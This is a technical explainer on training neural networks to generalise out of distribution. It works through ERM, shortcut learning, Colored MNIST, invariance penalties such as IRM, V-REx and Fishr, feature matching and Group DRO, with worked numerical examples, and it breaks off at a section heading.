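# Training neural networks to generalise beyond their training data: the objectives tried and what they achieve

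## Why is generalisation usually a by-product of training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers give it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. They usually want the network to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. This is called generalisation, and it has an easier and a harder form.

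*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) gives the example of a program that translates English into French after training on United Nations documents. New UN documents are statistically like the old ones, and doing well on them is in-distribution generalisation. Requests from ordinary users contain more colloquial phrases and sentences of different lengths, and doing well on those is out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Ordinary training optimises performance only on text like the UN documents, so any success with users' requests is a by-product. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to train for OOD generalisation directly by changing the loss, the training procedure or the data.

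### Risk, domains and shifts

Training needs a number to push down. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ gives the error of a predictor $f$ on one example, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss over a probability distribution $P$ of examples:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has all of $P$. Engineers have $n$ examples from it, so they minimise the average loss on those:

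$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a network. It rests on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that classical learning theory is inadequate when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

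Such a difference is called a distribution shift. It often comes from a change of domain, meaning the source or setting that supplies the data, such as a particular hospital or drawing style. In the image collection PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) uses PACS to illustrate the usual task of training on the sketches, cartoons and paintings and then classifying the photographs.

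Liu and colleagues sort shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift the inputs change, $P(X)$, while the relation between input and label stays put: a sketched dog looks unlike a photographed one, but both are dogs. Under concept shift the relation itself changes, $P(Y \mid X)$. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy, the same shadow may mean a tumour more often at one hospital than at another. (A change in how common each label is usually goes by the name of label shift.)

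Domain generalisation is the attempt to do well on a new domain after training on several labelled ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from unsupervised domain adaptation by the data available for training. If the new domain is a hospital, for example, engineers doing adaptation can train on its scans without diagnoses, while those doing domain generalisation have no data from it. Training on inputs from the new domain doesn't always help, however. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* describes a case in which adapting a network from product pictures to real-world photographs cut its accuracy by 10%, because lighting, angles and backgrounds differed too much.

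### What the training data leave open

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) ranks networks by their average loss on the training data, so two networks with the same training loss rank equally, however differently they behave on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

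One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.3 per day and the same early curve. Yet in the model, the one-day infection peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day infection with about 40%. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

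The same thing happens with real networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The variation between copies depended on how the images were altered, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

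All fifty copies lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and changing the seed shifted that drop by only a few points either way. D'Amour and colleagues regard their test as conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the possible equally good networks, and that seems right. Still, the similar drop across copies suggests that the shared architecture, data and optimiser push them all towards similar cues.

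*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network used location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

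In a less contrived, medical example, a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

The networks learned location and tokens, rather than shapes and lungs, partly because of the loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example that the network already gets right with high confidence contributes almost nothing to further changes of the weights. Once an easy cue handles most examples, little in the loss pushes the network to learn a harder one. Geirhos and colleagues also cite evidence that gradient descent, the standard optimiser, favours simple functions, though which functions are simple depends on the network's design. A convolutional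 network, whose structure makes location hard to use, would not have taken the shortcut with the stars. More data does not reliably help, because a larger collection tends to repeat the bias of the smaller one, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

### Colored MNIST

In the stars-and-moons task the training data do not favour the wrong cue; they merely fail to rule it out. There is a worse case, in which the wrong cue really is the better predictor during training. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and here a new seed would make no difference. The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey. They made it in three steps:

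1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which digit shape therefore predicts 75% of the time.
3. Choose a colour from the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap the colour with some probability. In the two training domains that probability is 0.1 and 0.2. In the test domain it is 0.9.

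Colour is a spurious correlation here because it predicts the label in the training data but not in later data. If the training domains are of equal size, the accuracy of each cue follows from how the dataset was constructed.

| Cue | Training domain with 10% swaps | Training domain with 20% swaps | Both pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

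On the pooled data, a network that uses both shape and colour can be no more accurate than one that uses colour alone. The odds that colour predicts the label correctly are 85 to 15 (about 5.7 to 1), against 75 to 25 (3 to 1) for shape, so the most accurate classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree. In the test domain, it is wrong 90% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports exactly this error rate for ERM in a simplified version with one bit for shape and one for colour.

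With real images, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for ERM on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, averaged over ten runs. The training figure is above the 85% that shape and colour allow, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. The test figure is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so shape had some influence. It could have had much more, since the same kind of network scored 73.0% on the test domain when trained on grey images. ERM relied mostly on colour because colour predicted the training labels 85% of the time and shape only 75%.

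Colour is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. This difference between domains is the one hint in the training data that colour is unreliable, and pooling the examples discards it. Reweighting the domains would not recover it, since colour is more accurate than shape even in the 80% domain. An objective has to use the difference directly, as the invariance penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues does, which raised test accuracy to 66.9%.

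Colored MNIST proves that ERM can fail badly, but not how often it does. Its spurious cue comes with a concept shift, because the label that best fits a red "3" changes between domains. A spurious cue can also arise without concept shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a variant in which biased selection of examples ties colour to the label while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same in every domain. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in the other image collections they use, the domain changes how pictures look and probably gives no information about the correct label. ERM has turned out to be hard to beat on data like these.

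### Why every method needs an assumption

Whether ERM picked the wrong cue depends on the test domain. If the two training domains stayed the same but colour was right 90% of the time in the test domain and shape was no better than a coin toss, the network that uses colour would be the better one. An objective computed only from the training data gives each network the same value in both cases, so it cannot favour the better network in both. A preference for shape therefore has to come from something other than the training data.

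Arjovsky and colleagues write the ideal goal as the worst risk over all the domains that might occur:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^{e}(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes unseen domains. An engineer can only minimise a substitute computed from the training domains, and an assumption has to connect that substitute to the risk across $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$. In his thesis Arjovsky calls the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand".

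Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proved a sharp version of this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. Their learner sees the correct yes-or-no label for every input in a finite region and must recover the rule for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. A network that has fitted five-digit addition perfectly and is then given six-digit sums is in the same position. They show that for any class of more than two candidate rules, no fixed amount of training suffices for every way of splitting the inputs into seen and unseen.

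If there are only two possible answers, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input. With infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules must therefore agree on infinitely many of them. A learner shown only those inputs cannot tell the two rules apart, however many it sees.

The theorem concerns exact recovery under the worst possible split, and real shifts are rarely that severe. Yang and colleagues add that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. I think the main lesson for practice is their point that a guarantee always depends on both the class of models and the particular split.

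Each family of methods therefore makes its own bet about the unseen data.

| Family | What engineers do | What must hold of the unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalties | Punish reliance on whatever differs between training domains | Patterns that are stable across the training domains stay stable in the new one |
| Worst-group objectives | Minimise the loss on the subgroup that does worst | The new data contain the same groups in other proportions |
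| Meta-learning | Rehearse shifts by holding out some domains or tasks during training | The real shift resembles the rehearsed ones |
| Flat-minimum objectives | Look for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss | Tolerance to changed weights brings tolerance to changed data |
| Randomised simulation | Vary the properties of a simulator at random | Reality falls within the variation |
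| Generated environments | Train an agent in many artificial worlds | New worlds share the structure of the generated ones |
| Broad training of language models | Train on very varied text and tasks | The new task draws on skills that the earlier ones also needed |

Arjovsky says it is hard to choose an assumption that helps a network generalise, because a very strong one will not hold in real problems and a very weak one will not improve anything. One example is the condition that training domains be "sufficient and diverse". Some proofs that a method will generalise rely on this condition, but *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that it is impractical and that guarantees which depend on it are weak.

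An example from wildlife monitoring suggests that even large, varied training data may not be enough for a network to generalise. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's perspective article *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*, March 2026) cites a network that learned to identify animals from over 3 million camera-trap images, collected in 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% within its training domain but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. This result dates from 2020, so it does not show how much accuracy the newest networks would lose. The article, which reports no new experiments, also cites 2025 work by Chan and colleagues on tracking the posture of birds in flocks, where the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand.

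In *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, a University of Exeter press release about the article, Murray warns that a system working badly can still seem very confident. She and O’Shea-Wheller think that, for now, the only true way to evaluate a network for a given deployment is to test it on data from that deployment.

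## Can a penalty make a network use only patterns that hold in every data source?

Invariance penalties are extra loss terms that penalise differences between training domains in the network's features, the best classifier for those features, the size of the errors, or the gradients. Several work well on Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. Theoretical results are much less encouraging for richer data.

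We can think of a network as two parts. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the input into a list of numbers, called features or a representation. A classifier $w$, often just the last layer, turns those numbers into a prediction.

### Matching the features

One approach is to make the features look alike in every domain. If nobody could tell from the features which hospital a scan came from, the classifier could not use the hospital as a cue.

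Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this idea into a network called DANN. They designed it for domain adaptation, but the same loss can compare several training domains. DANN adds a domain classifier $d$, which tries to identify the domain from the features:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w\circ\Phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(d\circ\Phi)$$

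Training adjusts the domain classifier $d$ to recognise the domain better, and adjusts the features $\Phi$ to make the domain harder to recognise while keeping the label predictable. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two aims for $\Phi$. A "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier lets ordinary training code update both at once. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation.

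The justification is an upper limit on the error in the new domain $T$, given a labelled domain $S$. Leaving out terms that shrink as the data grow, it is

$$R_T \;\le\; R_S + d(S,T) + \beta$$

Here $d(S,T)$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. If the best such classifier has error rate $\epsilon$, the distance is roughly $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The last term, $\beta$, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the two domains. DANN tries to reduce the other two terms but does not try to reduce $\beta$.

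Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced the domain classifier with a formula. They compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the features in each domain, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and penalise the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the norm adds up the squared differences between matching entries. With a single feature whose variance is 4 in one domain and 1 in the other, the penalty is $(4-1)^2/4 = 2.25$. Some versions also penalise the distance between the two domains' average features, which the original loss leaves out.

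Sun and Saenko tested the penalty on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three domains, training on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from another. Average accuracy over the six pairings was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without adaptation, and the gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.8 points. They point out that the penalty must be combined with the classification loss, because a network could otherwise bring the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

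There is a more serious problem when label frequencies differ. Suppose that half the scans at hospital A show pneumonia, and nine in ten at hospital B. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of scans at both. One that is perfect at A flags half, so at B it misses at least 40% of all patients and its accuracy is at most 60%. Flagging 70% at both hospitals only spreads the damage: the two error rates must always add up to at least 40 percentage points. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who use the same frequencies in an example, give a ceiling of 20% instead of 60%, which appears to be a slip.)

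In the upper limit above, the penalty has reduced $d(S,T)$ to zero and raised $\beta$ to at least 0.4. $\beta$ depends on the features, although people often treat it as a constant.

One remedy is to match the features separately for each label, comparing A's pneumonia scans with B's. That removes the problem with label frequencies. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, this matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST too, but it would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains.

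Plain feature matching fails even on the original Colored MNIST. The labels are about evenly split, so about half the images are red in every domain, including the test domain. A network that used only colour would therefore have the same feature distribution in every domain and incur no penalty. The relation between colour and label does change between domains, but comparing features without labels cannot detect this.

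### Comparing the best classifier in each domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, does compare that relation. The aim is to find features for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

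The sum is the ordinary training loss over the training domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The condition means that a new classifier fitted to any one of these domains alone would do no better in that domain than $w$.

Colored MNIST shows how this condition excludes colour. A classifier usually outputs log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. If a cue is right 90% of the time, the best log-odds for the label it indicates are $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20.

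| Cue | Best log-odds with 10% colour swaps | Best log-odds with 20% colour swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Digit shape | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The same shape-based classifier is best in both domains, but no single colour-based classifier is, because predictions from colour should be more confident in one domain than in the other.

Enforcing the condition takes a lot of computation, because training goes through many candidates for $\Phi$ and checking each one means solving a separate training problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty.

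The natural choice would be the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain, but it behaves badly. They show this with a small system in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise},\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$$

The right way to predict $Y$ ignores $X_2$, because the relationship between $X_2$ and $Y$ could change in a new domain. Let the features be $X_1$ and $c\,X_2$, and let the classifier use only the first. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier for a domain needs a larger coefficient on the second feature. In a domain where $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10, the squared distance between the two classifiers is $0.83\,(1+1/c^2)$ for any nonzero $c$.

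| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared gradient (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance grows as $c$ approaches the right answer and drops to zero only when $c$ reaches it, so gradient descent would move away from the solution. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ instead shrinks smoothly to zero as $c$ approaches the right answer. It is zero when $w$ is already the best classifier, because then no small change to $w$ lowers the loss. Using this gradient also avoids having to compute the best classifier.

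One loophole remains. Shrinking the features and enlarging $w$ to match would leave the predictions alone while making this penalty as small as anyone liked. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ at 1.0 and letting $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

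The gradient term measures whether multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in domain $e$. If so, the network is underconfident or overconfident there, respectively. A network that uses only colour and fits the pooled data outputs log-odds of 1.73, since colour is right 85% of the time overall. This makes it underconfident in one domain and overconfident in the other, and with cross-entropy the gradients are −0.087 and +0.087. Both gradients are zero for the network that uses only shape, and its total of loss and penalty is lower than the colour network's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

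In the original experiment, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy on the training domains, about 17 points lower than ERM, and 66.9% on the test domain, about 50 points higher. The remaining four-point gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the network still used colour a little.

### Equalising the errors

A simpler approach compares only the risks. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) assume that a new domain will differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from each other, but perhaps by much more.

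On Colored MNIST this assumption is exactly true. Colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training domain and 20% in the other. Any mixture of the two lies between those figures. If negative weights are allowed, however, eight times the second domain minus seven times the first gives $8\times 20\% - 7\times 10\% = 90\%$, which is the test domain. Krueger and colleagues first propose minimising the worst risk over such combinations, with a limit on the negative weights. A network can do well on extreme combinations only if its risk is nearly the same in every training domain, which leads to a simpler objective, V-REx:

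$$R_{\text{V-REx}} = \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

This $\beta$ is the penalty's weight and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the limit for DANN. A worked example can use error rates as the risks.

| Cue | Sum of the risks | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.0025 |
| Digit shape | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 |

The sum is 0.2 lower for colour, so the network uses shape only if $0.0025\,\beta$ is greater than 0.2, which means that $\beta$ must exceed 80. Real training uses cross-entropy, so the threshold is different, but a penalty may still have no visible benefit until its weight is very large.

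*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the square root of the variance as the penalty and proposes a way to set the penalty's weight from theory. In the example, the square root is 0.05 for colour, so the threshold falls from 80 to 4, but the choice between the two cues is the same.

Krueger and colleagues kept all the settings found for IRM, replaced its penalty with their own, and got 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in the test. They mark some of the results in that comparison as tuned on the test set. Such tuning makes a method look better than it is, which matters a great deal in comparisons with ERM.

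V-REx also did better than IRM on three variants of Colored MNIST in which the mix of labels, digits or shades of colour also differed between the training domains. The comparison was repeated with 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, to check that unlucky settings did not explain the result. Where the domains differed most, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials for the three variants. V-REx therefore still failed with more than three quarters of the settings in every variant.

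Unlike IRM, V-REx penalises the correct rule when one domain is noisier than another. If a network predicts temperature from sensor readings in two domains, and the second is noisier, the correct rule might have a squared error of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The variance of those risks is 2.25, so V-REx penalises the rule for noise that no rule could remove. A network can lower the penalty by predicting less accurately in the quieter domain. The IRM penalty is zero because the same rule is best in both domains. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly in simulated regression tasks with this kind of uneven noise.

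### Matching gradients

*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) compares gradients instead. Each training example has its own gradient, the direction in which it would push the weights. Fishr computes how much these gradients vary between examples within each domain, then penalises the squared difference between each domain's variances and the average over domains.

Matching gradient variances across domains also achieves much of what V-REx does, because larger errors produce larger gradients and domains with unequal risks tend to have unequal gradient variances. The variances also approximate the curvature of the loss, so matching them makes the loss respond similarly to small weight changes in every domain. On Colored MNIST, the squared gap between the two training risks was 0.01 under ERM and about 0.000004 with variance matching. For large networks, Ramé and colleagues compute the gradients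 in the last layer only, which added 2.7% to training time in one of their tests.

They also ran the main penalties side by side on Colored MNIST, ten times each, all with settings chosen for IRM.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr on all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr on the feature extractor only | 65.6% | 73.8% |

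Fishr (last row) has the highest test accuracy, but it scored eight points higher in the test, where colour was reversed, than in training. A network that ignored colour would score about the same in both, because shape is equally reliable in both. Fishr's network seems to have learned to predict slightly against colour, which helps in this test but would hurt in a new domain where colour related to the label as it did in training. High accuracy on the reversed test domain therefore does not prove invariance. Ramé and colleagues regard Colored MNIST as a proof of concept that cannot ensure success on real data.

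### How many domains does it take?

Colored MNIST has one unreliable cue and two training domains. Real photographs have many unreliable cues, which can combine in ways that two domains do not expose.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and grass and clouds both tend to appear with cows. The strength of each cue is how far its average differs between the two animals, and we assume that the cues are equally noisy everywhere.

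| Cue | Country A | Country B | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Clouds | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Grass + clouds | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Grass and clouds are each unstable across the training domains, but their sum is stable there and predicts the wrong animal in the new country. If cows are equally common in A and B, the sum has the same distribution and the same relation to the label in both, and predictions based on it have the same risk. DANN, CORAL, IRM and V-REx would therefore not penalise a network for using it. Adding a third training country would probably reveal that the sum is unstable, but a third cue could then make the problem undetectable again.

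Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which each input is a mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. They prove that if the mixing is linear, IRM finds the ideal predictor when there are more training domains than environmental features. With as many domains or fewer, the solution relies on environmental features. A predictor that uses only environmental features can then even have a lower training risk than the ideal one, so minimising the risk would favour it.

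Colored MNIST meets this threshold because it has two domains and one unreliable cue. The image collection PACS has three training domains when one is held out, but drawings surely differ from photographs in more than three ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than domains.

The proofs supporting these methods also require many domains. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if the training domains are sufficiently different and there are at least $d - r + d/r$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 domains. They call the result pessimistic because two domains were enough in their image experiment. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal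 risks identify the true causes in a linear system, given three different interventions on every input, or 300 interventions for 100 inputs.

These numbers support the argument in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that requiring "sufficient and diverse" domains is impractical. Theorists were still working on such questions in late 2026. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) concerns how much data is needed, and *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) applies Landau's theory of phase transitions, from physics, to invariant learning.

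Rosenfeld and colleagues have a worse result for non-linear networks, for which they construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training domains and has a nearly optimal IRM objective. On a domain whose environmental features are far enough from those in training, this predictor behaves like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed. This is possible because the training domains cover only small regions of the input space. A flexible network can follow one rule inside those regions and another outside them, where no penalty computed from training data applies.

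This proves that a bad solution exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Networks trained with IRM did not behave this way on Colored MNIST, where the test images show the same digits and colours as the training images in different combinations. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues cite an argument from related work that IRM can beat ERM only if the domains overlap substantially. The result of Rosenfeld and colleagues is a real concern for a medical network used with a new type of scanner, because the network may well face inputs unlike any in its training data.

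### What the gradient penalty misses

IRMv1 can choose the wrong predictor even with unlimited data and domains. Kamath and colleagues show this with their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, in which the labels are −1 and +1, the network outputs a number, and the loss is half the squared error. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains, and 90% of the time in the test domain.

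They compare ERM, the full two-level IRM problem, and the simplified problem behind IRMv1, in which the classifier is a single number.

| Objective | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version has a higher test loss than ERM, even though its penalty is exactly zero. The two cases below show how that can happen.

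| Case | Network's output | True average label in the two training domains |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both point to +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 and 0.93 |
| Shape points to +1, colour to −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 and 0.50 |

The network is too confident when the cues agree and too cautious when they disagree. The gradient term only measures whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the loss. It wouldn't in either domain, because the two mistakes cancel, so the network keeps using colour. The full version of IRM would compare each output with the labels separately and rule this predictor out.

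All three predictors in this example classify by shape, so they are equally accurate, and the failure affects only their confidence. That is serious for a doctor who reads the output as a probability, but milder than the collapse of ERM on Colored MNIST. With the error rates of the original task, the simplified problem has the same solution as the full one.

Kamath and colleagues raise two further difficulties. If several predictors are invariant, the one with the lowest training loss can generalise worse than another. And since engineers have only samples, chance differences between datasets can make a truly invariant predictor look slightly variable, so a strict penalty would reject it.

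### What the repairs achieve

Arjovsky and colleagues foresaw part of this, noting that a linear classifier may let some non-invariant predictors through. They suggest testing invariance against a larger family of classifiers. This works in the two-bit example, since the full version of IRM allows any classifier and reaches 0.18. It is much harder with real images, because it requires estimating how often each label occurs at each level of the network's output, in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues saw invariance break down at extreme outputs in their own network, and suspected that the scarcity of examples there was the cause.

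*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reformulates the original two-level problem as a game. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses causal reasoning to go beyond the linear models that the original guarantee covers.

V-REx fixes the two-bit example. The flawed predictor has training losses of 0.15 and 0.17. If the penalty is strong enough to force these losses to be equal, the best remaining predictor ignores colour and has a loss of 0.18 everywhere.

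None of this solves the shortage of domains. The sum of grass and clouds has equal risks in both countries, and it would also satisfy the full version of IRM with any family of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to the alternatives to IRM they consider, including V-REx and the penalty of Xie and colleagues. A better formula can close the gap between IRM and IRMv1, but we can learn that a so far stable cue will later fail only from more varied domains or from knowledge outside the data.

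The penalty also often has nothing to correct. Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, a network that uses the whole input already satisfies IRM's condition, and Krueger and colleagues do not expect IRM to improve on ERM there. V-REx can still help by giving more weight to the domain with the larger error, but that is a different benefit from removing a spurious cue.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in much of image classification, people label a photograph by looking at it, and apply much the same rule to a cow on a beach as to a cow in a field. ERM then has a good chance of working if there is plenty of data. Invariance penalties can help more when the label doesn't come from the image, such as when an X-ray is labelled using a biopsy result.

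## Does training for the worst-off group of examples help?

An invariance penalty is meant to identify unreliable cues from the training domains, but engineers sometimes already have a good idea which cues those are. If they suspect that a network will judge a bird by its background, for example, they can sort the training examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and train the network to do well on whichever group it handles worst. This greatly improves accuracy on rare groups, but balancing the groups often works nearly as well. Neither approach guarantees much about kinds of data missing from training.

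### The largest risk instead of the average

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest risk over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;R_Q(f)$$

Arjovsky and colleagues would ideally minimise the worst risk over all domains that might occur. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has an objective of the same form, but engineers choose a set of distributions whose risks they can estimate.

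Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example in which ERM and the worst-case objective pick different classifiers. One classifier has an error rate of 0.3 on every domain. Another has an error rate of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half, which is no better than tossing a coin if the labels are yes-or-no. If the domains are equally large, ERM picks the second because its average error is lower (0.25). The worst-case objective picks the first because the second's largest error is 0.5.

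Much depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the network may prepare for implausible cases at the expense of likely ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore use only mixtures of known groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This gives the objective of Group DRO, where $\hat R_g(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples in group $g$:

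$$\min_f\;\max_{g}\;\hat R_g(f)$$

Their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

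Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. In real training the second group's loss would fall as its weight rose, so the weights would shift more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes about as long as ordinary training.

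Group DRO can still lead to a classifier that relies on the wrong cue if the groups are badly chosen. On Colored MNIST, if the groups are the two training domains, the worst-group error is 20% for a classifier that uses colour and 25% for one that uses shape, so Group DRO selects colour, as ERM does. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, the colour classifier is always wrong in two of them. The shape classifier is wrong 25% of the time in all four, so Group DRO selects shape.

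### Waterbirds

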